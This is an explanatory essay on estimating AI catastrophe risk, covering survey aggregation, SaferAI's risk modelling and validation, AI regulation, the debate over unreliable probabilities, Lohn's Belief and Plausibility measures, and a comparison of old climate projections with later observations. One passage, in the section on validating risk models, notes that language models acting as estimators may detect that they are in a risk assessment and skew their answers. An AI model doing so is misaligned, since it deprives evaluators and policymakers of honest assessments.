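Most of the dispute was about how to get one number from such a wide spread. The simple average of the 5,000 products was about 9.6%. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, which gives less weight to the high values. If two estimates are 1% and 50%, their simple average is 25.5%. In odds, they are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1. The geometric mean of these odds, which is the square root of their product, is about 1 to 10, or a probability of 9.1%.

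Defenders of the geometric mean pointed out that it has done better than simple averaging at combining many people's forecasts on past questions. Critics replied that this is a different problem. Suppose you think the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. The chance that the event happens is then 25.5%, so you should be willing to pay $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if it does. Somebody who used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 9.1%, would turn down this good bet. The critics are right. If the spread represents what a decision-maker doesn't know about the risk, the simple average is the probability to act on, and the 1.6% is too low. The essay's author had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and cared more about the spread itself.

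The second problem is that the random mixing lowers the average. If one person gives each of six steps a 10% chance and another gives each step 99%, their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, the average product is only 2.6%, because nearly every combination includes some of the first person's 10% answers. In the survey, keeping each person's answers together raised the simple average from 9.6% to 17.3%.

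Mixing different people's answers makes sense if those who give high answers throughout are just pessimistic, but not if the answers go together because the steps are linked. Soares and Carlsmith gave different numbers for two of their three steps at least partly because they disagreed about how suddenly AI abilities will grow, and whoever is right about that will tend to be closer to the truth on both steps. The author accepted this as the strongest objection, but thought the links in the survey were too weak to change the general conclusion that low-risk worlds are more common.

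The essay shows that an average of 10% or 20% can combine two quite different situations, one in which the risk is tiny and another in which disaster is more likely than not. Knowing which one we are in would be very useful. In the survey, one of the steps that best distinguished them was whether people could stop a misbehaving AI from gaining more and more power.

### A method for modelling AI risks

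The estimates above mostly come from one person's judgement or a survey of many people's. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025 by a group at SaferAI, sets out a more formal procedure. It defines risk as the product of three things: how often somebody starts a harmful sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to run to its end, and how much harm results.

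Since nobody can model every possible misuse of AI, the group classifies scenarios by who acts, against whom and by what means, and selects a representative set. It then breaks each scenario into parameters and first estimates these for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI. It has mostly worked on cyberattacks, for which the table gives an invented example.

| | Without AI | With AI |
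|---|---|---|
| Groups carrying out this kind of attack | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 8 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $36 million |

No parameter here rises by more than 60%, but the expected damage more than triples. In a real model, the chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities for each stage of the attack.

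To fill in the second column, the group looks for measurable signs of what an AI system can do, such as its score on a standard test of hacking skill. Experts then estimate how much a system with a given score would change each parameter. They follow a structured procedure in which they estimate, discuss their reasons and estimate again. Few people know both AI and the relevant field well, so the group also tries language models as estimators, after comparing their answers with those of human experts.

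Experts give each parameter a most likely value and a range. Finally, a computer runs a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing a value for every parameter from its range, calculating the damage, and repeating this many times. If 8% of the runs give damage above $1 billion, the estimated probability of exceeding $1 billion is 8%.

Murray and colleagues argue that numerical results can be compared with other risks and with fixed limits. United States aviation rules, for instance, require that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Numbers also make mistakes easier to discover. If a model predicts that AI will raise damage tenfold and damage hardly changes, something in the model is wrong, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to refute. Listing the steps of an attack, even before adding numbers, can reveal a bottleneck,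 a single ability without which the attack fails. Developers can then concentrate their safeguards on it.

These are good reasons to use the method for cyberattacks, which happen every day and leave records that can be used to estimate the first column. The group also intends the method to cover loss of control over AI, for which no such records exist, so nearly every number would have to come from the kind of judgement that Carlsmith used.

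### Testing a model of something that has not happened

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that models like theirs are hard to validate because there is little data on harm traceable to AI. Jackson and colleagues examined the problem further in a paper that followed a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling. Murray and three others from SaferAI co-wrote it, so some of its criticism is of their own approach.

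A company that models flood risk can compare its results with flood records. Jackson and colleagues write that nobody can do this for catastrophic AI risks, and that the purpose of the models is to avoid waiting for the outcomes that would make it possible. Near misses might help, but there are few good records of them. Even in cybersecurity, reports of damage vary widely between sources, and databases of software flaws usually don't record whether an attacker used AI. As more attackers use AI, it will become harder to find out what they could have done without it.

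The workshop's first suggestion was to test how sensitive the model is to its inputs. Analysts can change each parameter and see how much the result changes, or check whether the same few parameters remain the most important when different experts supply the numbers. These tests show where better evidence would help most, but they don't show that the model is right, since a stable model can still leave out the main danger. Some models fail even these tests because their conclusions change substantially within the plausible range of the inputs.

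A more promising suggestion is partial validation, testing one part of the model when nobody can test the whole. Developers already run trials to measure how much an AI system helps beginners with a difficult task, such as a hacking challenge. If the organisers decide at random who gets the AI, the difference between the groups is a fair measure of its effect. Jackson and colleagues propose comparing the trial's result with the risk model's estimate before adding the result to the model.

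Suppose experts estimated that AI would raise a beginner's chance of success at one stage from 10% to 25%. In a trial with 200 people, 11 of the 100 without AI succeed and 14 of the 100 with it. Chance alone would rarely produce a result as low as 14 if the true figure were 25%, so the experts probably overestimated how much AI helps at this stage. This would be some reason to doubt any estimates they made for the other stages too.

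This is an out-of-sample test, but only of one number, for beginners, under the trial's conditions. It doesn't measure how many people would attempt an attack or how defenders would respond. As at Yucca Mountain, the components also affect one another. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be linked, and one with ten parameters has 45. Most current models treat the parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at one stage of an attack is likely to be good at the others. Testing each stage separately would miss this. Organisers could test some of the links by having participants attempt several stages in sequence, but nobody should carry out the most dangerous sequences for a trial.

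Some studies have found that when language models serve as the experts, their estimates agree closely with those of human experts, but on these questions the human experts disagree with each other and nobody knows who is right. Language models are also the kind of system whose risk the analysts are trying to measure. As they become more capable, they may detect that they are part of a risk assessment and skew their answers.

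Several participants thought that existing models effectively give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. Such a model may still be good enough for comparing safeguards. Two models that give different estimates of the damage can still rank safeguards the same way by how much damage they would prevent. Showing that an AI system is safe enough to release is harder, because the developer needs an upper bound.

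### What the law asks for

Regulators have started to require this kind of work before there is an agreed method for doing it. The European Union's AI Act has a Code of Practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code asks signatories to carry out both "systemic risk modeling" and "systemic risk estimation". The modelling measure applies to the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

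California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks and publish their assessments and safeguards. Jackson and colleagues summarise the law as covering risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for severe harms and to report critical safety incidents.

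These laws largely leave the choice of method to the companies. The European Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues say there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. Two companies could therefore assess the same danger with different scenarios and kinds of model, reach results that nobody can compare, and both say they followed the Code.

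## The view that AI catastrophe probabilities are too unreliable for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not act on numbers like Carlsmith's 5%. They claim that existing estimates are so poorly supported that they mislead anyone who bases a law on them. They accept in principle that a unique event can be assigned a probability, and they don't object to researchers or companies using such estimates.

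Errors in these probabilities matter more than errors in most forecasts because the stakes are so large. If AI had a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected loss would be 80 million lives, and a government might reasonably consider stopping AI development. If the chance were 0.01%, the expected loss would be 800,000 lives, which might justify only much milder measures.

### Three ways to support a number

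According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic only by counting similar past events, deducing the probability from a theory, or relying on personal judgement.

To estimate an event's probability from past frequencies, a forecaster needs a reference class, the set of past cases to count. Car insurers have good ones, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which past accidents they use. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. In 2015, someone estimating the chance that Greece would leave the euro could have counted failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the main uncertainties,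 which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

No asteroid has destroyed a civilisation, but scientists can estimate the chance that one will. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extend the relationship to larger ones. They use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor say this works only because an asteroid impact is a purely physical event. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a human brain, and then to guess how much that is. Even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the system.

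A regular pattern in past data supports a forecast only if there is reason to expect the pattern to continue. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The chance that an attack kills at least a given number of people falls along a nearly straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. Extending the line to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover only a thousandfold range of deaths, and the line has to continue over another ten-millionfold range. A slight downward bend would reduce the estimate by a factor of a thousand or more, and the slope had already changed a lot during the 50 years studied. Even for asteroids, according to titotal, nobody has data on whether people would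 manage to deflect one.

That leaves personal judgement, and the estimates differ enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, fairly high estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times as large as fairly low ones from skilled general forecasters. A forecaster's good track record may not justify trusting their estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a good record on elections would not make us believe someone who announced that aliens would land within a year. They also argue that we could not tell from any record of past forecasts whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks.

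### Could a track record expose an exaggerated risk?

To support this last claim, they imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, so if an event has a 0.2% chance, F says 0.2% and G says 1%. They then ask how many forecasts it would take before F had a 95% chance of getting the better average score.

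The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who says 70% scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't, and scores closer to zero are better. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that detecting this kind of exaggeration would take around a hundred million forecasts with this score, and around a trillion with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). They concluded that the exaggeration is undetectable in practice.

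The answer depends heavily on whether F and G forecast the same events. Their scores differ only when the true probability p is below G's minimum, e = 0.01. For such an event, F's expected advantage is

p × ln(p/e) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − e))

Averaged over all events, including the 99% on which they agree, this comes to about e²/4, or 0.000025 per forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor assumed that F and G forecast different events. In that case one of them may get an easier set or better luck. A single score has a variance of about 0.25, so the difference between two averages of N scores has a variance of 0.5/N. By a normal approximation, F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected advantage is 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

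N = 1.645² × 0.5 / 0.000025² ≈ 2 billion

This is even more than a hundred million, because their calculation gave only an order of magnitude and dropped the constants. But if F and G forecast the same events, luck affects them equally wherever they agree. The difference between their scores on one event then has a variance of only about 0.000025, and

N = 1.645² × 0.000025 / 0.000025² ≈ 110,000

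The same calculation for the Brier score gives an even larger contrast.

| Forecasts needed from each | Narayanan and Kapoor | Different events | Same events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 100 million | 2 billion | 110,000 |
| Brier score | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 80,000 |

Only about 1,100 of the 110,000 events have a true probability below 1%, and only those help to distinguish the two forecasters. Five or six of them should happen, whereas G's forecasts imply eleven. The normal approximation is rough when so few events are expected to happen, and a more exact calculation raises the number of events required from 110,000 to about 140,000. Testing F and G only on events with a true probability below 1% would therefore take about 1,400 events.

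Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose G gives a 1% chance to each of a series of events whose true chance is one in a million. If none of the first 300 happens, G is probably wrong, because there would be only a 5% chance of that result if the 1% estimates were right.

So a track record can, in principle, expose exaggerated risks. In practice, it is hard to find several hundred unlikely, independent events whose outcomes will be known soon. Even then, somebody would have to argue that skill at judging those events carries over to AI catastrophe. This is the problem of the missing reference class again, and it is a better argument against relying on track records than the figure of a hundred million forecasts.

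Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring gives uncertain forecasters an incentive to give high estimates, because the logarithmic score has no limit on the penalty for assigning 0% to something that then happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that a risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. Her best forecast under this score is the average, about 1%, which is a hundred times the value she thinks most likely. She is not exaggerating by reporting it, because 1% is also the right number to act on, for the reason given in the last section.

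### What a government has to justify

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts people owes them an explanation, unlike someone who bets on a horse. If it wanted to forbid companies to release AI models that anyone can download and run, it would have to explain to everyone who benefits from such models why they must give them up. A forecaster's probability, given without reasons, would not explain this.

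For the same reason, they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They discuss at length why estimates might be too high, for example because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They also accept that estimates might be too low for other reasons, but they find those reasons less persuasive and set them aside because nobody is using low estimates to argue for restrictions.

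The Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) recommends policies that would help whether or not catastrophe is likely, such as AI incident reporting, whistleblower protection and early warning systems. The same writers' latest essay, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted, but argues that a restriction needs a stronger justification if it is based on harm that has not yet occurred. It calls for an even stronger justification if the restriction falls on companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if the government bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

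This argument would still apply if the forecasts improved somewhat, since reasonable people might still reject the assumptions behind them. But people who think the risk is high could also reasonably object to being exposed to it without their consent. As Narayanan and Kapoor state it, the principle protects people the government restrains but not people it leaves at risk. More accurate probabilities would not settle whether a government needs a better reason to forbid something than to allow it, which is a question of political philosophy.

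### Replies

The most common reply is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say that it is low. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a response from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", objects to treating great uncertainty about a danger as certainty of safety. It compares the debate to one about Covid in early March 2020. Some people extended the growth curve from Wuhan and expected a pandemic. Others thought that very bad outcomes were usually unlikely and that the forecast rested on too many unproven assumptions. By the time anyone could prove the assumptions, it would have been too late to prepare.

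The group chose this example with hindsight, and mentions that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. Its point is that a lack of good evidence for a danger is not good evidence against it, which doesn't depend on how often scares turn out to be justified.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they never said the risk was zero, but their own advice includes forecasts. In 2024 they wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, asked by how much, and what range of estimates their preferred policies were meant to suit.

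Refusing to estimate probabilities is hardest when a policy would help under one view of AI but do harm under another. In the Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that encouraging the release of open models will help if AI develops as they expect, but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to encourage it cautiously anyway. Suppose that open models would do 1 unit of good if they are right about AI and 100 units of harm if they are wrong. The policy is worthwhile only if the chance that they are wrong is below about 1%. They don't estimate that chance, but their advice depends on something like an estimate. Measures that help in either case avoid this problem, which is a good reason to adopt them first, but the arguments about AI policy are mostly about measures that don't.

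Another reply is that Narayanan and Kapoor hold AI forecasts to a higher standard than other forecasts. In 2025 they called AI catastrophe a "speculative" risk, because further research might show that the true risk is zero, and said that nuclear war is not speculative in this sense. The AI Futures Project answers that nobody has a solid probability for nuclear war either. On Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to take seriously the danger that AI will erode social trust, although there is no precise model of that. The AI Futures Project is right that the difference between the two risks is one of degree, but it is much easier to find a policy that makes sense at both 16% and 40% than one that makes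 sense at both 0.01% and 10%.

Hickman also argues that giving numbers makes forecasters accountable. If someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, we have a reason to discount what they say about its dangers, and we can only count their errors if their forecasts are precise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as AI benchmark scores, but deny that skill at predicting these shows any skill at predicting extinction. A later section reviews the evidence on whether it does.

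### Why the estimates are so far apart

None of these replies narrows the range of estimates. titotal suggests several reasons for the spread, one of which is that people have little to limit how far off their guesses can be. Someone who doesn't know the population of Tanzania can still tell that it is between a few thousand and 20 billion. People have no similar lower bound for the probability of extinction, because one in a thousand and one in a billion can both sound "very unlikely".

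The wording of the question can also greatly change the answer. When researchers asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, they gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen or is used to. On this account, being asked for a percentage makes people think of numbers between 1 and 100, while the lightning example makes them think of very small chances.

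Trying to be humble can lead people to make estimates that are too high. Someone who knows little about volcanoes might say that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a 5% chance of an enormous eruption in the next 50 years, because being 99% sure that it won't erupt would seem arrogant. Scientists' best estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is 700 times lower.

Multiplying the probabilities of steps can have the opposite effect (see the last section). In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming he had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. Trump won the nomination, and titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring how much success at one stage raised the chance of success at the next.

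Finally, forecasters influence one another. If a respected researcher estimates a 5% chance of catastrophe from a new danger, others may start from that figure, and within a few years it may look like the community's moderate view. Their agreement is then weak evidence that the estimate is right.

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of AI risk are probably too high. The estimates vary so widely that many must be badly wrong, but titotal's examples show large errors in both directions, so we can't tell from the spread which ones are wrong. The survey result is a good reason to distrust any estimate based on only one form of the question.

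### Belief and Plausibility

Some of the disagreement may arise because people have to express several different judgements as one number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking for them separately. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. There are at least three reasonable answers to whether the next roll will show a star.

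| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly does the evidence support a star? (Belief) | 1/6 | One face certainly has a star |
| How likely is a star? (Probability) | 1/3 | One of the three faces you have seen has a star |
| How far is a star still possible? (Plausibility) | 4/6 | Only two faces certainly have no star |

The difference between Belief and Plausibility, 3/6, is due to ignorance about the three unseen faces. If you had seen all six, the three answers would be the same. Belief and Plausibility don't require any assumption about the unseen faces, but the probability of 1/3 is based on the assumption that they are like the ones you have seen. If you instead gave each unseen face an even chance of having a star, the probability would be 5/12.

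For AI risk, Lohn suggests that experts give three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. Here are four of his invented experts.

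| Expert | Certainty for | Certainty against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 25% |
| B | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 25% |
| C | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.1% |
| D | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 25% |

If asked for a probability, A and B would both answer 25%, but A claims to know everything relevant and B claims to know almost nothing. C and D give probabilities that differ by a factor of 250, as two groups of forecasters did in one study. C and D agree about how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and disagree only about the evidence against it.

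A decision-maker can find this out by also asking how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers show whether research is worth funding, since new evidence could change B's mind much more than A's. They also help explain the policy dispute. In Lohn's terms, Narayanan and Kapoor want Belief to be high before a government restricts anyone, while the AI Futures Project thinks high Plausibility is reason enough to prepare.

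The three numbers are still personal judgements, and Lohn says that policymakers should be as sceptical of them as of probabilities. It is also unclear how to combine different experts' numbers. Suppose that one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If both assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32, and the Plausibility is 1. If both instead assign the rest to certainty that no catastrophe will happen, their agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and their agreement on safety is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, which leaves 0.29 where they conflict. One standard method, Dempster's rule, discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so that Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or about 0.04. Another, Yager's rule, counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

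Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If the experts have read the same articles, Lohn recommends something closer to an average. He calls the variety of methods and results an important shortcoming.

Belief and Plausibility don't settle what to do either. In the last section, spending $1 billion to halve the chance of a $1 trillion disaster was worthwhile if that chance was above 0.2%. Expert B's Belief is 0.1%, so an official who went by Belief, which counts everything unknown as safe, would refuse. B's Plausibility is 99.7%, so an official who went by Plausibility would pay, because it counts everything unknown as disastrous. An official who wants something in between has to decide how much of the ignorance to count as danger, and the result is a probability again.

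## Does matching the past predict the future? Climate projections against later observations

A hindcast is a weak test of a climate model if its builders could tune it to the record. A fairer test is to compare projections published decades ago with what happened next, because nobody could have tuned those models to temperatures that had not yet occurred. Enough time has now passed to do this for global temperature and sea level.

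### How modellers tune

Modellers mostly tune climate models to match things other than past warming. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 23 modelling centres, 22 of which said they adjust parameters, most commonly to get the planet's energy balance right. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and radiates almost the same amount back to space as heat. An error of 1 watt per square metre in a model's balance typically shifts its average temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Clouds have a net cooling effect of about 20 watts per square metre, so a 5% error in that effect is enough to cause such a shift, and nobody knows the effect that accurately. Modellers therefore adjust uncertain cloud parameters, such as the speed at which cloud ice falls. Faster-falling ice leaves fewer ice clouds, so the model absorbs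 more sunlight but also loses more heat, and modellers look for a speed at which the two roughly match.

Modelers have a lot of freedom in choosing a climate model's parameters. In *Tuning the climate of a global model*, Mauritsen, Stevens and colleagues (2012) built three versions of their own model with different but plausible parameters. They also noted that the warmest model of the time was on average almost 3 °C warmer than the coldest, a difference about four times the warming of the twentieth century. Projections usually give changes in temperature rather than absolute temperatures, which removes much of this offset.

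Modelling centres disagree about whether to also tune to past warming. In the 2017 survey, 35% of respondents rated it very important or decisive in developing their model, and 30% said they would not consider it at all. RealClimate (2016), a blog run by climate scientists, estimated that about half of modelling groups do not tune to past trends. The post responded to an article that quoted the modeller Isaac Held as saying that all models had been tuned to the warming record.

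*Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) openly describes how a team at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology tuned its model to match past warming. After the team corrected some programming errors, the model's sensitivity, meaning the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide, rose from 3.5 °C to about 7 °C. A model that sensitive would have warmed about half a degree more than the real world had, so the team aimed for 3 °C. To check each change overnight, they ran the atmosphere alone twice, once with observed sea temperatures and once with the sea 4 °C warmer, and compared the energy flows. The most effective change was to make shallow clouds mix more with the surrounding air, so that low cloud thinned out less quickly as the model warmed. The final sensitivity was 2.8 °C, and the model then matched past warming very well.

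That match is not evidence for the model, because the team chose the sensitivity to produce it. But the record could still help rule out alternatives. Mauritsen and Roeckner calculated that if they had instead kept the sensitivity of 7 °C and more than doubled the cooling from aerosols, the total warming would have been about right, but the model would have been too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s.

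The temperature record had influenced the Hamburg group even before it openly tuned its model to match that record. The group had long seen no need to add the effects of aerosols on clouds, because the model's simulation of past warming looked reasonable without them. Matching the record can also make a model less realistic. Of the three GFDL versions described earlier, the one that best matched past warming needed cloud droplets to start turning into rain at a smaller size than observations support, according to Hourdin and colleagues.

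### Seventeen old projections

The fullest comparison of old projections with later temperatures is *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020). They searched for papers from before the early 1990s that projected both global temperature and carbon dioxide, and added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports. This gave 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They compared each with observations from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. (They analysed the 2007 IPCC report separately, because ten years was too short to say much.)

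A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed rates of warming included zero. By this standard, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

A projection can miss because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases, or because the modellers assumed the wrong emissions. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues used the transient climate response (TCR), the warming at the moment carbon dioxide has doubled after rising 1% a year. They estimated it for each projection, and for the real world, as

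implied TCR = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in human-caused forcing)

where 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide. Suppose the world warms by 0.9 °C while forcing rises by 1.8 watts. The implied TCR is 1.85 °C. A model that projected 1.2 °C of warming from a rise of 2.4 watts would have the same implied TCR. It projected a third too much warming, but only because its forcing was a third too high.

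Measured this way, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. This is the usual headline, and it suggests that removing errors in forcing makes the projections look better. But Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than forecasting no change. The average score was 0.69 by both methods, which means that the typical error was about 31% of the observed change. Removing the forcing errors helped some projections and hurt others:

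| Projection | Skill for warming over time | Skill for implied TCR |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The two projections from 1970 got the temperature right partly because their errors cancelled. In both, as in several other early models, the atmosphere adjusted to a forcing at once. This ignored the heat that the ocean takes up and made the projected warming too large. Both also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small. Wallace Broecker's 1975 projection had the same two faults, and he later published a paper called *When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons*.

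### Hansen's three scenarios

In 1988 James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, presented his group's model projections to the US Senate. Scenario A assumed fast-growing emissions, Scenario C assumed drastic cuts, and the group considered Scenario B perhaps the most plausible. The Scenario B projection overestimated warming through 2017 by about 54%, and critics have often cited that projection as a failure.

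The model's forcing rose 27% faster than actual forcing, mainly because the world emitted less methane and fewer halocarbons (industrial gases) than the modelers had assumed. Since 1.54 / 1.27 is about 1.21, the model warmed about 21% too much for each watt of forcing. The wrong forcing therefore explains a little over half of the error, and the remaining 21% is small enough to be consistent with observations.

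Implied TCR is a fair measure only when the projected forcing grows at roughly the real rate, as it did in most of the 17 projections. Scenarios A and C did not meet this condition. In Scenario A the forcing rose 97% too fast but the warming was only about 62% too high, so the model seems to respond too weakly. In Scenario C the forcing stopped rising around 2000, and the same model seems to respond far too strongly. This happens because the ocean takes decades to warm, so temperature lags behind a fast-rising forcing and keeps rising after the forcing levels off.

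### Should errors in forcing count?

Errors in projected emissions should not count against a climate model when the aim is to test its physics. Climate modellers cannot be expected to foresee economic growth or treaties. A government deciding how much to cut emissions also needs to know how much warming each level of forcing would cause.

But an engineer who designed a drainage system in 1988 for the warming in Scenario B would have prepared for 50% more warming than occurred, and the sound physics behind the projection would not have helped. For that engineer, the relevant count is the 10 out of 17 projections that matched the observed warming, including those from 1970 that matched by luck. The engineer could have used several scenarios instead of one, but would then have needed an estimate of how likely each was, which a climate model can't provide.

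The 14 also deserves some caution because nobody measures total forcing directly. Hausfather and colleagues used 1,000 estimates of it, which differ largely because the effect of aerosols is so uncertain. If the world warmed by 0.9 °C and forcing rose by between 1.5 and 2.5 watts per square metre, the implied TCR could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.2 °C, and a model within that range would pass. Part of the improvement from 10 to 14 may therefore come from a wider range of passing values. Manabe's projection still counts as consistent on implied TCR, although its skill fell from 0.84 to 0.51.

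These 17 projections are not independent tests, because five come from two papers by Hansen's group and all 17 cover parts of the same rise in temperature. A forecast of no change is also an easy benchmark to beat. By the 1990s, simply extending the recent trend would have beaten it. The 1970s projections were a harder test, because many people then thought the world had been cooling for decades. A model without a realistic greenhouse effect would probably have failed that test, so these projections are the strongest part of the record. But they mostly support the basic physics, since the earliest models were simple energy-balance calculations without the detailed treatment of clouds in today's models.

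### Sea level

In 1996 the IPCC projected that the sea would most likely rise by almost 8 cm over the next 30 years. Satellites had only just begun to measure global sea level, so the IPCC could hardly have tuned its projection to their data. *Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era* (Törnqvist, Conrad and colleagues, 2025) compared the projection with the satellite record. The actual rise was about 9 cm, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*.

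The IPCC's projection of total sea-level rise was only about 1 cm too low, but it underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm. It must therefore have overestimated the other contributions, such as the expansion of warming water and the melting of glaciers, by about 1 cm in total. These errors partly offset each other while ice sheets contributed only a few centimetres, but they may not if ice sheets become the main source of sea-level rise. Scientists in 1996 knew little about how warm ocean water can destabilize the Antarctic ice sheet from below, and ice from Greenland has also flowed into the sea faster than they foresaw.

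People who build sea walls need projections for their own coast, where sea-level rise can differ a lot from the global average. In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo and colleagues (2026) tested the regional projections in the IPCC's 2013 report against satellite measurements for 2007–2022. Winds and currents can raise or lower the sea in one region for years, so they first filtered out as much of this natural variation as they could. The projections then agreed with the measurements within the 90% confidence interval over 96% of the ocean area studied.

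The 96% is encouraging, but it is not a fully independent result, because the researchers tried three filters and preferred the one that brought the measurements closest to the projections. That is a kind of tuning, applied to the data instead of the model, although they had independent reasons to think that this filter removes natural variation well. The measurements also disagree with one another. The projected rise was 4.0 mm a year and the measured rise was 3.7 mm, but the separate estimates for ocean changes and melting land ice, which are less certain than the total, add up to only about 2.5 mm.

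### Where the models are wrong

Global averages are the easiest quantities to get right, because regional errors can cancel. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well models reproduce 27 trends of many kinds. It classes 10 as successes, 7 as partial successes (usually the right direction but the wrong size), 6 as discrepancies and 4 as uncertain. Most of these comparisons are hindcasts, so the successes are weaker evidence than a correct projection would be. The failures are more informative, because the models got these trends wrong even though their builders could have checked them against the observations.

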